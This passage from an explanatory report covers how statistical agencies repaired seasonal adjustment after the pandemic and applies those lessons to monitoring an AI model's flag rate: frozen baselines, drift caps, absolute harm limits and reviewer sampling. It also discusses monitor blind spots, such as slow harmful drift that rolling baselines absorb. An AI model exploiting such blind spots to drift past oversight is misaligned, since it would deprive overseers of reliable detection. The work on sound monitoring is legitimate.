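BLS had calculated the seasonal factors for the claims series before the pandemic, so pandemic data could not leak into them. But the factors were multiplicative, so the adjustment grew as claims rose. MoveReg, the program BLS used for weekly data, could not produce additive factors, so Monsell rewrote it. BLS also added an outlier for each week of the pandemic. After discussions with the Labor Department, BLS supplied new factors in August.

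Erica Groshen, a former head of BLS, pointed out in Axios' *Labor Department admits seasonal adjustment distorted unemployment data* that an administrative agency published the claims figures without oversight from national statisticians, and argued that BLS would need funding to produce them itself. This institutional explanation is compatible with Monsell's account. The change took work because of the software, and nobody had prepared for it, perhaps because responsibility was divided. As early as April, some economists had publicly advised readers to use the unadjusted figures.

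On September 3, the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020) switched to additive factors for the latest week but left the earlier weeks unchanged, so the latest figure was not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Week ending | Unadjusted claims | Adjusted claims | Added by the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31, 2019 | 179,516 | 219,000 | 39,000 |
| August 22, 2020 | 825,761 | 1,011,000 | 185,000 |
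| August 29, 2020 | 833,352 | 881,000 | 48,000 |

Unadjusted claims had risen by 7,591, but the release reported that adjusted claims had fallen by 130,000. The new adjustment was much closer in size to the one from a year earlier, so it was probably an improvement. The reported fall was still misleading, because it compared figures adjusted by two different methods. Haver Analytics calculated in *New Seasonal Adjustment Complicates U.S. State Claims Data* (2020) that with a consistent method, adjusted claims had risen to 883,000. The Labor Department had explained the new method at the top of its release, but a reader who saw only the headline change would have thought layoffs were falling. BLS revised its treatment of claims again in 2023.

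### Ireland, New Zealand and Australia

Ireland's Central Statistics Office closely followed Eurostat's recommended approach. *Seasonal adjustment of Irish official statistics during the COVID-19 crisis* describes how a small central team took over the adjustment of most series. The team tested the latest value as an additive outlier and, when the next value arrived, tested whether a level shift or a transitory change could replace the outlier. It kept the rest of each model fixed until the annual review.

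The team knew when restrictions had begun and which industries they affected, so it used a t-statistic threshold of about 2 instead of relying on automatic detection, which usually requires about 4.

The right label was not always clear from the data. Irish construction fell in the second quarter of 2020 and partly recovered in the third. This could have been a transitory change, or a level shift in the second quarter followed by an outlier in the third. The team chose the transitory change, partly because it was simpler, and planned to review the choice when the fourth-quarter figures arrived. In most monthly series, a sequence of level shifts fitted best, because activity moved in steps as the government imposed and lifted restrictions.

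New Zealand's statistical office, Stats NZ, found that its standard method put too much of the shock into the seasonal and trend components. According to its statement in Scoop's *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, it used additive outliers to keep the abrupt disruption of the June 2020 quarter out of the historical seasonal pattern. *Synthetic bridge over troubled data* (Enright, 2024) describes a later Stats NZ method that replaces the disrupted data with artificial values that continue the old seasonal pattern.

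The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) waited longer before accepting that a change was lasting. It normally publishes both trend and seasonally adjusted series, but it suspended most trend estimates after the first effects of the pandemic. The trend depends directly on whether a fall is an outlier or a level shift, which nobody could yet know. The seasonally adjusted series depends much less on that distinction, so the ABS kept publishing it. ABS's *Labour Force, Australia* (2020), released in October, still had no trend estimates but gave a seasonally adjusted unemployment rate of 6.9% for September.

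The ABS also moved badly affected series from concurrent adjustment to projected factors, which it calls forward factors. ABS's *International travel services time series* (2020) explains the limits of this method. In April 2020, short-term visitor arrivals fell by 99.7%, to 2,250, but the projected factors still reflected the usual seasonal pattern of travel. In May, foreign visitors' spending in Australia fell by $27 million in the original data but rose by $100 million after adjustment. The ABS kept publishing the adjusted series but based its commentary on the original data.

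Whiting and Zhang (2020), in *Seasonal adjustment throughout periods of significant disruption and uncertainty*, proposed that in the following years the Australian Bureau of Statistics wait for three observations before accepting a level shift and at least three years before accepting an abrupt change in the seasonal pattern. The bureau could act sooner if outside information, such as a permanent change in the timing of government payments, made a lasting change nearly certain.

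Whiting and Zhang compared the consequences of accepting a seasonal change too early and too late. An agency that accepts one too early may have to reverse its revisions, which confuses users. An agency that waits too long publishes a more volatile series in the meantime and later has to revise more of it. They preferred to wait, partly because official statisticians generally avoid making predictions. If a seasonal pattern had clearly changed but there was too little data to estimate the new one, they proposed suspending the seasonally adjusted series as well.

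Ireland could relabel an outlier after one more observation, while the Australian proposal required three. Neither paper tests which rule gives more accurate results. The Irish rule can put a lasting fall into the trend sooner, but its labels are more likely to need changing again.

### What carries over to AI monitoring

The company can copy the agencies' practice of keeping unusual data out of the baseline without hiding them. While it investigates the 30 days at 2.6%, it can exclude them from its estimate of normal behaviour but still show them on the dashboard, labelled as provisional.

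A team monitoring an AI system can stop updating a moving baseline while it investigates a change, much as the Australian Bureau of Statistics stopped re-estimating its seasonal factors and switched to projected ones. Otherwise the baseline would absorb the change, as seasonal factors can under concurrent adjustment, which re-estimates them with each new observation.

The choice between additive and multiplicative factors applies to the company's weekly cycle. In the earlier example, the flag rate was 1.8% on weekdays and 2.5% at weekends, with an average of 2.0%. The weekend rate was 0.5 percentage points, or 25%, above average. If the average rises, the additive and multiplicative factors will predict different weekend rates.

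| Average flag rate | Weekend rate, additive | Weekend rate, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.25% |
| 8.0% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

Either method will do at 2.6%, because the difference is only 0.15 points, well below the daily standard deviation of 0.63. At 8.0%, the wrong choice could cause a false alarm every weekend or hide a real problem.

The September claims release is a warning for any team that changes its method. If the company adopts a new judge or weekly adjustment, it should recalculate earlier days' figures with the new method before reporting a change. If it can't, it should mark the break on the chart and not calculate a difference across it.

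One advantage the agencies had over the company was a long history. The BLS payroll survey uses ten years of data for its seasonal factors, while the company has 60 days and can't wait three years to confirm a new pattern.

The second was a huge shock with a known date and a public cause. In Monsell's model of weekly claims, the outlier for late March 2020 has a t-statistic of 185, while the company's rise has one of about 2.4 after correction for autocorrelation. That would pass the Irish threshold of 2, but the company can use such a low threshold only if it has a logged release or other outside evidence for the date.

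The agencies also had good reason to expect much of the old seasonal pattern to return, because winter weather, school holidays and Christmas would continue after the pandemic. A company whose provider permanently replaces a model has no similar reason to expect the old behaviour to come back.

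## What later revisions showed about the 2020 repairs

The 2020 repairs kept official figures usable during the crisis. The agencies learned only later, as they re-estimated the seasonal factors with more data, whether the repairs had also kept the pandemic's effects out of those factors.

### The claims revision of April 2023

In early 2023, US employers were announcing layoffs, but seasonally adjusted unemployment claims were mostly below 200,000 a week. On April 6, the Department of Labor's *Revision to Seasonal Adjustment Factors* (2023) raised the figure for the week ending March 25 from 198,000 to 246,000. It also raised the four-week average from 198,250 to 242,000, so the problem wasn't limited to one week.

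The unadjusted count for that week was 224,193 claims. Dividing it by each adjusted figure gives the seasonal factor used to calculate that figure. The table compares these factors with those for the same part of the year in 2020 and 2022.

| Week ending | Unadjusted claims | Adjusted claims | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 28, 2020, factor set before the pandemic | 6,015,821 | 6,867,000 | 0.88 |
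| March 26, 2022, revised | 197,128 | 214,000 | 0.92 |
| March 25, 2023, as first published | 224,193 | 198,000 | 1.13 |
| March 25, 2023, revised | 224,193 | 246,000 | 0.91 |

The first 2023 factor implied that late March normally brings 13% more claims than an average week, while the revised factor implied that it brings 9% fewer. The revised factors for 2022 and 2023 come from the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence. The 2020 factor is better evidence because BLS calculated it before the pandemic. It suggests that the seasonal pattern in late March had hardly changed and that the estimate of it had gone wrong.

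The most likely cause is the surge in claims at the end of March 2020. The first 2023 factor lowered the week's figure by about 26,000 and the revised one raised it by about 22,000, a difference of 48,000. That is 0.8% of the 6.0 million claims filed in the last full week of March 2020. The outlier variables therefore had to absorb almost the whole surge, because even a small part left in the data could make late March look like a time of year when layoffs are usually high.

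According to the Department of Labor, the effects of the pandemic had become clearer by 2023, so the models now used different sets of outliers. BLS statisticians Evans and Doherty explain in *Seasonal Adjustment Methodology for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims Data* that the early pandemic seemed to call for very large level shifts, but the rise in claims wasn't permanent. BLS had to replace the level shifts with additive outliers and transitory changes because keeping them could distort the adjusted data in future years.

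BLS also returned to multiplicative factors for current data, but that change can explain little of the revision. At 246,000 claims, a seasonal dip of 9% is about 22,000. A fixed dip estimated at 2019's average level of 218,000 would be about 20,000. Both methods raise the late-March figure, and they differ by only about 2,000 claims.

The faulty factors had hidden a rise in claims. Axios' *Jobless claims aren't as low as they seemed* puts average weekly claims in the first three months of 2023 at 194,000 under the old factors and 220,000 under the new ones. Combined with the four-week averages, these figures show that claims rose 3% under the old factors, from about 192,000 a week in the first eight weeks to 198,000 in the last four, and 16% under the new ones, from 209,000 to 242,000.

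Users could have suspected this without a better model. The unadjusted count for the week ending March 25 was 14% higher than a year earlier, a comparison that needs no seasonal factor. Axios also reports that Ronnie Walker of Goldman Sachs predicted the revision the day before and noted that higher claims better matched the number of layoff notices companies had filed.

In September 2020, the Labor Department had mistakenly changed the method for the latest week only. This time it revised the earlier weeks too, so its release correctly reported that claims had fallen by 18,000, to 228,000, in the week ending April 1. Anyone who compared that figure with the 198,000 published a week earlier would have seen a rise of 30,000 instead.

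### Hybrid adjustment and a new model

The claims series now has a hybrid seasonal adjustment. According to BLS's *Seasonal Adjustment for Weekly Unemployment Insurance Claims*, the factors are additive from the week ending March 21, 2020 to the week ending June 19, 2021, and multiplicative before and after. Evans and Doherty put the end of the additive period in July 2021. BLS normally revises the last five years of factors every year, but it has frozen the factors for the additive period.

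For consistency, BLS publishes all the factors as ratios. In the earlier invented example, the fixed dip of 22,000 claims would become a ratio of 0.993 at an underlying level of 3 million, but 0.90 at 220,000. A ratio calculated this way describes only the week it came from, so it shouldn't be used for another year.

On March 14, 2024, BLS replaced the model itself with a structural time series model, which Evans and Doherty write as

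claims = trend + seasonal effect + holiday effect + outlier effect + irregular movement.

The trend has a level and a slope, and both can change a little every week. The seasonal effect is a sum of waves of different lengths, whose heights can also change gradually. This method suits weekly data better than X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which requires every year to have the same number of periods. A year can contain 52 or 53 weeks, and a holiday such as Easter can fall in different weeks from year to year.

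Estimating the model takes two passes. A forward pass, the Kalman filter, predicts each week's figure from earlier weeks, then corrects the estimates when the actual figure arrives. The prediction errors should look like random noise, so any pattern in them is a sign that the model is wrong. A backward pass, called smoothing, then revises every earlier estimate using later data.

Smoothed estimates use data from after the date being estimated, so they look better than any estimate that could have been made at the time. If a team uses them to remove the weekly cycle from old data before testing a monitor on it, the monitor will seem to perform better than it would on live data.

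On March 27, 2025, BLS again updated the factors from 2020 onward, after adding another year of observations and corrections to the data. It left the additive period unchanged. Evans and Doherty say that the first revision to a year's data is generally much larger than the fifth and last, so the newest factors are the least certain.

### What BLS found when it reviewed payroll employment

For the payroll survey, BLS first kept pandemic data from distorting earlier years by running the seasonal adjustment twice, once without that data. A year later, it had enough data to try a single run with a better set of outliers. For its 2021 annual review, BLS compared a version that allowed only additive outliers with one that also allowed level shifts and transitory changes.

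BLS compared the versions using the AICc, which measures how well a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each extra variable, much as PELT does for each break. Across 4,918 series, the wider set of outliers did better in 48% and additive outliers alone in 52%. But the wider set did better in 68% of the series that count all employees. Additive outliers alone did better in most series for hours and earnings, which the pandemic disrupted less. BLS used whichever version did better for each series.

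The overall result was nearly a tie, but the choice mattered more for the headline figure. Employers normally add workers in April, and the table shows how many of those jobs each version counted as seasonal.

| April | Additive outliers only | All outlier types | Published before the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 704,000 | 819,000 | 804,000 |
| 2018 | 569,000 | 798,000 | 824,000 |
| 2019 | 423,000 | 774,000 | 843,000 |
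| 2020 | −609,000 | 794,000 | 980,000 |
| 2021 | −669,000 | 787,000 | 781,000 |

With additive outliers alone, the job losses of April 2020 changed the estimated seasonal pattern for April from the usual rise in employment to a fall. The distortion also affected earlier years, and was larger the closer they were to 2020. In April 2021, employers added 1,050,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment. The version with only additive outliers would have reported an adjusted gain of 1,719,000, compared with 263,000 for the version with all outlier types.

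The revisions were much smaller with the wider set of outlier types. From January 2017 to October 2021, the seasonal part of the monthly change in employment moved an average of 88,000 jobs from the published figure, compared with 246,000 when only additive outliers were used.

Small revisions don't prove that the factors are right, since an agency that never updated them would have no revisions. BLS judged the versions partly by how closely they matched what it had published before. But the case against the additive version is stronger than this comparison alone, because nothing about the labour market suggests that employers had begun to cut jobs every April.

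BLS projects seasonal factors for consumer and producer prices in advance, so these series needed a similar repair only when BLS next re-estimated the factors. BLS then identified the price indexes that the pandemic had affected, estimated the effects with time series models, and removed them before calculating the seasonal patterns. According to its *Timeline of Seasonal Adjustment Methodological Changes*, BLS applied this treatment to consumer prices in January 2021, when it published revised data for 2016 to 2020.

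### Seasonal echoes

A single shock that distorts the seasonal factors can reappear in later years as a false seasonal pattern, which economists call a seasonal echo. The company's weekly cycle could produce one within days. Suppose its baseline contains eight Saturdays, seven with a flag rate of 2.5% and one that an outage pushed to 10.5%. The Saturday average is then 3.5%, so an ordinary Saturday will look one percentage point better than expected, and a real rise to 3.5% will look normal.

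Wright (2013), in *Unseasonal Seasonals?*, argued that the 2008–09 recession distorted the seasonal adjustment of US statistics. The worst of the recession came in early 2009, and the adjustment partly mistook it for a change in seasonality. For the next few years, the seasonal factors for that time of year were too low, so the adjusted figures were too high. Wright proposed letting seasonal factors vary less from year to year, which would reduce these errors but make the factors slower to follow a real change.

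Not everyone agrees that there was an echo. Hungnes, Skjerpen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implications of not controlling for known events in seasonal adjustment* that Evans and Tiller also studied US labour data in 2013, using a similar sequence of outlier variables. Evans and Tiller concluded that the recession had not affected the adjustment in later years.

In *Reasonable Seasonals?* (Liberty Street Economics, March 2021), David Lucca and Jonathan Wright estimated how much the pandemic was still influencing the official seasonal factors for payrolls. They repeated the BLS adjustment but treated every industry as an outlier in every month from March 2020 onward, then compared their results with the official ones. BLS had manually treated industries with about 90% of employment as outliers in April 2020, and a slowly shrinking share after that.

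Lucca and Wright predicted that official job growth would be about 90,000 a month too high in March and April 2021. They expected it to stay too high until late summer and then become too low. This forecast can be roughly checked against the payroll review, which gives 2021 job growth both as published and with all outlier types.

| Month in 2021 | Published before the review | All outlier types | Difference |
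|---|---|---|---|
| March | 785,000 | 704,000 | −81,000 |
| April | 269,000 | 263,000 | −6,000 |
| May | 614,000 | 447,000 | −167,000 |
| June | 962,000 | 557,000 | −405,000 |
| July | 1,091,000 | 689,000 | −402,000 |
| August | 483,000 | 517,000 | +34,000 |
| September | 379,000 | 424,000 | +45,000 |
| October | 648,000 | 677,000 | +29,000 |

The differences are in the forecast direction in all eight months, including the reversal in August. Their sizes match less well. The April difference is close to zero, and those for June and July are several times larger than the 90,000 predicted for spring. The review also changed the models and added a year of data, so the differences aren't purely an echo of 2020. Still, the forecast is evidence that a team can find an echo in advance by estimating its baseline with and without the disturbed period.

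Lucca and Wright suggested that an agency could treat every month as an outlier until the economy returned to normal or settled into a "new normal", and then restart the estimates with a level shift. This would prevent echoes, but the agency would take longer to learn any new seasonal pattern.

### A smaller shock that automatic detection missed

Two much smaller disturbances in Norway were harder to notice than the pandemic because they came at the same time of year, which made them look seasonal. New rules for housing sales reports reduced the number of homes for sale in early 2022, and easier lending rules let more people borrow from the start of 2023. Both changes probably raised house prices early in the year, when prices normally rise anyway.

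Because the pattern was stronger, the adjustment program selected its shortest seasonal filter. In the middle of a series, this filter averages five years with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Near the end, it relies more on the latest years, so 2022 and 2023 strongly influenced their own seasonal factors. When Hungnes and colleagues calculated the factors without those two years, adjusted prices fell by 3.6% between May and November 2023, compared with the published fall of 0.9%.

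Norway's central bank raised its interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point in December 2023 and wrote in its assessment that house prices had "increased a little in recent months". Hungnes and colleagues conclude that this description could be wrong. House prices were only one part of the bank's assessment, so it might have raised the rate anyway.

The program's automatic outlier detection, with the usual t-statistic threshold of 4, found three outliers, in March 2020, December 2021 and August 2022, but the adjusted series stayed about the same. Each month's disturbance was too small to stand out, but two years of them changed the seasonal pattern. Two of the program's eleven quality measures indicated abnormal seasonality in recent years, but the overall score, a weighted average of all eleven, was acceptable.

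The choice of adjustment program also affected the results. In January 2024, the publisher of the price series switched to another program, TRAMO-SEATS. Applied to the same unadjusted data, TRAMO-SEATS gave a fall of 1.8% from May to December 2023, or 2.6% with outliers for every month of 2022 and 2023. It was less prone to error than the old program, but its results still improved when outliers were included to account for the changes in the law.

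### Comparing adjustment methods

Abeln and Jacobs (2022), in *COVID-19 and Seasonal Adjustment*, compared three methods on Dutch GDP and US unemployment claims. X-13ARIMA-SEATS needed special treatment for the crisis, but STL, which repeatedly smooths the series and gives little weight to unusual values, did not. STL's adjusted claims matched the unadjusted figures at the height of the crisis, so it treated none of the surge as seasonal.

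The third method, CAMPLET, which Abeln and Jacobs helped to develop, never revises an earlier figure. It divides each new forecast error between the trend and the seasonal pattern. If the error is unusually large, CAMPLET adjusts more slowly. If a similar outlier occurs one cycle later, it treats the seasonal pattern as having changed and adjusts faster. With default settings, it still attributed part of the 2020 surge in claims to seasonality, and that mistake would be permanent because CAMPLET makes no revisions.

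For most of the period, the three methods gave similar results. Abeln and Jacobs expected later revisions to make the crisis look less deep, as X-13 and STL would reassign part of it to the trend or the seasonal pattern.

Abeln and Jacobs changed their conclusions between versions. In *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* (2021), they had said that CAMPLET needed no special treatment and, using data up to January 2021, had found a "structural increase" in US claims after the crisis. Their 2022 article no longer reports a structural increase. From late March to the end of 2022, adjusted claims were between 182,000 and 222,000 a week, close to the 2019 average of 218,000. The change that had looked like a new regime after ten months was transitory, but it took more than a year to fade.

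None of these comparisons can show which method is most accurate, because nobody can observe the true seasonal pattern of a real series. Abeln and Jacobs therefore call for simulations in which the researcher chooses the seasonal pattern, adds a shock and checks how well each method recovers it. Monsell's simulation, described earlier, tested only the size of multiplicative adjustments. A monitoring team can run the fuller test with little effort by adding an artificial outage to its own stable data.

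### The missing month of October 2025

A government shutdown created a different problem in October 2025, when BLS couldn't survey households. Mutikani (2025), in *Delayed US employment, CPI reports are due this week, with many gaps*, reported that this caused the first gap in the unemployment rate series. BLS shows the month as a dash in its household survey tables. It also published no overall consumer price index for October and said it couldn't give users specific guidance on how to handle the gap.

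The BLS productivity program uses the household survey to estimate the hours of self-employed people and can't leave a month blank, so it filled October with a weighted combination of September and November. But BLS marked October as missing during seasonal adjustment so that the filled-in values wouldn't influence the seasonal models. It had kept the abnormal values of 2020 out of its seasonal factors for the same reason.

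A filled-in value can distort a baseline even if it looks reasonable. Suppose the company's judge fails for a day and the company replaces the missing flag rate with the average of the rates from the day before and the day after. If days are independent, that average has a standard deviation of 0.45 points instead of the usual 0.63, and it is closer to the neighbouring rates than a real measurement would be. If this happens often, the company will underestimate the flag rate's noise and overestimate its autocorrelation.

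Because of the gap, BLS also had to change how it weighted the November household survey. This increased the standard error of the unemployment rate by 6%, equivalent to losing about 11% of the sample, and BLS warned that errors might remain slightly larger than usual for a few months. BLS still made its annual revision, publishing updated seasonal factors for the household survey in the *Employment Situation* for December 2025, with revisions back to January 2021.

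## Deciding whether to keep, adjust or replace the baseline

Once the company has confirmed a change and looked for its cause, it must choose one of four standards for judging the days that follow.

| Choice | What the company does | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the baseline | Leaves the unusual days out and goes on expecting 2.0% | The rate has returned to 2.0%, or the company is repairing a fault |
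| Adjust its level | Expects 2.6%, with the old spread and weekly pattern | A lasting cause, a good estimate of the shift, and no sign that the spread or weekly pattern changed |
| Re-estimate it | Calculates the level, spread and weekly pattern from days after the change | A lasting cause and enough new days |
| Suspend comparison | Shows the rate without a baseline or an alarm threshold | Proof that the old baseline no longer applies, but too few days for a new one |

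Adjusting the level takes less data than a full re-estimate, because a few weeks of data can give a fair average but little information about the spread. With ten independent days of data, the standard deviation is still uncertain by about 24%. Suspending comparison is a last resort, since a team without a baseline can easily miss a second fault. While comparison is suspended, the team can use some of the other alarm responses Xie lists, such as auditing or a fallback system.

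### When to recalculate

Hospitals in England face the same decision with their control charts. *Making data count* (2019), a guide for staff from NHS England and NHS Improvement, tells them to recalculate a chart's limits only if a shift in the data is statistically significant and has lasted long enough, and a real change in the process explains it.

The guide uses dice to show what goes wrong otherwise. It plots 15 weekly rolls of an ordinary die, then 12 with 20 added to each (scores of 21 to 26), then three of a die numbered 4 to 6 with 10 added (14 to 16). An analyst who never recalculates the limits will probably miss the final drop, because the last three scores are still far above the original range. An analyst who recalculates the limits from the first four scores after the jump gets false signals of a change in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although the die and the added 20 stayed the same.

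Four observations are too few even when days are independent and follow a normal distribution. Helm and colleagues give a formula for the false alarm rate of limits set three standard deviations from the average, when the average and standard deviation are both estimated from a short window. Under those conditions, limits from four days give a false alarm about one day in 13. With 10 days it is one in 53, and with 30 days one in 160, compared with one in 370 if the true average and standard deviation are known.

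The hospital rule treats improvement and deterioration alike, so a hospital could recalculate its limits after a lasting decline and get no further warning. The company should therefore add the condition that a named person must decide the company can accept the new rate. If nobody will make that decision, the company should keep the old baseline and repair the assistant.

### Provisional labels and review dates

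On the day of an alarm, the company rarely knows which choice is right. It can label the change provisionally and review the label on dates it sets in advance:

1. On the day of the alarm, label every day since the estimated break date as provisional. Leave those days out of the baseline, stop any automatic updating, and set reviews for two, four and eight weeks later.
2. At each review, compare the days since the break with the old baseline, and look at the latest two weeks separately.
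3. If the rate has returned to its old level, relabel the change as an outlier or a transitory change and keep the baseline.
4. If the rate has stayed at its new level, the cause is known and lasting, and someone has accepted the new behaviour, relabel it as a level shift. Then adjust or re-estimate the baseline.
5. Otherwise, leave the label as it is until the next review. If the cause is still unknown at the last review, suspend comparison instead of accepting an unexplained rate as normal.

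Several reviews are necessary because some changes fade slowly. If a rise of 0.6 points shrinks by 5% a day, about 0.3 points remain after two weeks, 0.14 after four and 0.03 after eight. At the first review, a team could easily mistake the fading rise for a level shift.

Fixed dates also limit the number of tests. With three reviews, the company can keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5% by requiring a difference of 2.4 standard errors each time, instead of 1.96. If it could review the label whenever it liked, it might pick a day when the rate happened to support the decision it preferred.

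The company should archive the old baseline even after the last review. Eurostat expected statistical offices to relabel their first crisis outliers, and the 2023 claims revision showed that level shifts could need replacing even after years.

### How much old data to use after a break

Suppose 10 days have passed since a lasting change on a known date. The average of those days has a standard error of 0.63/√10, or 0.20 points. Pooling them with the 60 old days gives a steadier average, but six sevenths of the data describe the old level. The typical error, counting both the noise and this bias, is

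error = √[(n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² × δ² + s²/(n₁ + n₂)],

where n₁ is the number of old days, n₂ the number of new ones, δ the size of the shift and s the daily standard deviation. If the shift was 0.6 points, the pooled average has an error of 0.52, far worse than 0.20. If the shift was only 0.1 points, the pooled error is 0.11, and throwing away the old data would nearly double it.

| New days | Error, new days alone | Error, pooled, shift of 0.6 | Error, pooled, shift of 0.1 | Break-even shift |
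|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

These figures assume that days are independent. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the error of the 10-day average rises to about 0.35 points and the break-even shift to about 0.37, using the approximate formula from earlier. Old data is therefore worth keeping for longer when days are autocorrelated.

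Pesaran and Timmermann analysed this trade-off for economic forecasts in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006). They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a forecaster should use more old data when the break is small, when there are few new observations, or when the data become noisier after the break. Sometimes it is best to keep only some of the old data. With 10 new days and a shift of 0.3 points, their formula implies keeping about three old days. That would hardly be worth the trouble, since it reduces the error only from 0.20 to 0.19.

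The formula also needs the size and date of the break, which a forecaster usually has to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore simulated series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th and measured how much each method reduced the mean squared forecast error compared with using all the data.

| Method | Large break | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Only data after the estimated break | 60% | 14% |
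| Best mix of old and new data, by formula | 57% | 12% |
| Average of forecasts from many window lengths | 44% | 21% |

The formula did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because errors in the estimated break date carried over into the mix. For the large break, the average estimated date was the 62nd observation, which was 13 observations too early. Averaging over many windows needs no break date, and it did best when the break was small and hard to find. When there was no break, dropping the data before any detected break raised the error by only about 2%, because the procedure seldom detected one.

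If the company's shift is real, it is large compared with the break-even values. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, turned this comparison into a test. Old and new data together forecast at least as well as new data alone if the shift is no larger than one standard error of the difference between the two averages. The usual test checks for any shift, and its 5% threshold is 3.84 when the date of the shift is known. Boot and Pick test whether the shift is large enough that including the old data makes the forecast worse, which raises the threshold to 7.00.

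After 10 days at 2.6%, the company's statistic is 7.8 if days are independent but only 2.6 if their autocorrelation is 0.5. With that autocorrelation, it takes 17 days at 2.6% to pass the usual threshold and 38 to pass the stricter one. For the roughly three weeks in between, the company could have significant evidence of a change but still lack good grounds for discarding its old data. In a large set of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks that mattered for forecasting were two to three times rarer than breaks detected by the usual test.

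A monitoring team has to consider more than forecast error. A pooled average of 2.1% matches neither regime, and a chart centered on it would raise alarms at the new normal. While the evidence is weak, the company is better off keeping the old baseline and the provisional label. If the break date is uncertain, the company can also exclude the days around that date from both periods.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

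A team whose system changes often may prefer a rolling baseline, which updates itself, to a series of separate decisions. Helm and colleagues compared the two in a simulation of five AI agents that answered 50 questions. The right answers to ten of the questions changed from time to time, as a weather report would, and agents could learn the new answers by asking one another. This learning was desirable, because agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than chance.

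The monitor summarised how the whole group's answers differed from one step to the next. With fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, it raised repeated alarms as the agents went on learning. With limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps, it stayed mostly within bounds. Rolling limits can also hide slow harmful change, because they follow any gradual movement, whatever its cause. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate change and detect all harmful change.

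The simulation is better evidence of how the problem arises than of how large it is in practice. All the agents used the same small model, and each could talk to all the others. The researchers also calculated their summary from the whole run, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have seen.

*Cautious learning* describes fixed and rolling baselines as opposite ends of a trade-off and proposes a baseline that normally updates but stops updating when there are signs of a change.

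Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, had proposed delaying each update. Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022), in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*, describe the rule. Each day, the team measures how far the new value is from the baseline average in standard deviations, squares that distance, and adds it to a total. It updates the baseline only when

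total of squared distances < A × d − B,

where d is the number of days since the last update, and Capizzi and Masarotto suggest A = 1.5 and B = 50.

If nothing has changed, the squared distances average about 1, so the right-hand side exceeds the total after about 100 days. After a rise like the company's, the squared distances average about 1.9, so the total grows faster than the right-hand side and the old baseline normally stays in place.

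The rule works less well for small shifts. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the squared distances average 1.25, so an update comes after about 200 days, which is about as long as a Shewhart chart takes to detect a shift of that size. In one simulated setting, with 50 baseline observations and a target average run length of 370, Huberts and colleagues found that more than 60% of Shewhart charts updated their limits with shifted data before raising an alarm. This did less damage than the figure suggests. Updating with some shifted data could even speed up detection, probably because a larger sample made the limits more precise. As in Pesaran and Timmermann's trade-off, slightly wrong data can be better than too little data.

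### A frozen reference, a cap and an absolute limit

The company can also keep its original 60 days of data as a frozen reference alongside the rolling baseline. It would compare new data with the rolling baseline every day to detect sudden changes, and with the frozen reference every few months to measure the total change since the start.

Suppose the flag rate rises by 0.3 points each quarter, and each time the company finds a plausible reason and resets the baseline. After a year the rate has risen 1.2 points to 3.2%, although no single step was larger than half the daily standard deviation. The company can limit this by capping total drift from the frozen reference. With a cap of 1.0 point, the first three steps bring the total to 0.9, and the fourth would exceed the cap and need approval from someone outside the monitoring team.

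The cap has to be well above the noise. The difference between two 60-day averages from an unchanged system has a standard error of 0.20 points when the autocorrelation is 0.5, so chance alone would often trigger a cap of 0.3 points. The cap should also apply to the standardised rate, which holds the mix of users constant. Otherwise a new group of customers could move the rate most of the way to the cap without any change in the assistant.

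A frozen reference also needs upkeep. Each new judge has to rescore the original conversations, which privacy rules may require the company to delete. After a few years the old requests may have little in common with current ones.

Both baselines describe what is usual, which may still be harmful. The company therefore also needs an absolute limit based on how much harm it can tolerate. For example, it could restrict the assistant's medical answers whenever reviewers confirm more than two cases of dangerous medical advice in a week. Re-baselining would not change this limit, which would still apply while the company had suspended comparison with the baselines. The limit should be a count rather than a rate, because the same rate harms twice as many people if the number of users doubles. If such cases normally occur once every two weeks, the count would exceed the limit by chance about once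 in 70 weeks.

This limit works only if somebody finds the cases. A judge that misses dangerous answers would keep the count low, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of conversations that the judge did not flag. Even if reviewers read 200 a week and find nothing wrong, the judge could be missing violations in up to 1.5% of unflagged conversations, or about 29 a day.

Helm and colleagues did not test a frozen reference combined with a rolling one, and their conjecture implies that the combination would also have gaps. A harmful drift of 0.9 points, for example, would stay below the cap. But the cap sets a known limit on how far the baseline can move before somebody has to justify the change.

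### Parallel runs and splicing

If the measurement changed and the assistant didn't, the company can convert its old figures to the new scale. Official statisticians call the artificial jump caused by a change in method a discontinuity. They measure it with a parallel run, using the old and new methods side by side for a while. They can then splice the series by moving the old figures to the level of the new ones.

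van den Brakel, Krieg and Smeets (2025), in *Estimating monthly indicators for Consumer Confidence using Structural Time Series Models*, describe how Statistics Netherlands did this. In January 2017 it changed its consumer survey in five ways at once, including the sampling, the questionnaire and a switch from telephone interviews to web forms with telephone follow-up. For three months it ran both versions, with about 1,000 respondents a month in each.

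The share of people who said the economy had improved over the past year was 11.4 percentage points higher in the new survey than in the old one, with a standard error of 1.3. A change in public opinion could not explain the gap, because both surveys covered the same months. The old survey first offered only "better", "worse" or a neutral answer, then asked whether the change was large or small. The new one offered "a little better" from the start, so people who had noticed a slight improvement probably no longer chose the neutral answer.

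The researchers also estimated the jump with a time series model, which compares the months before the switch with those after it.

| Evidence used | Estimated jump | Standard error |
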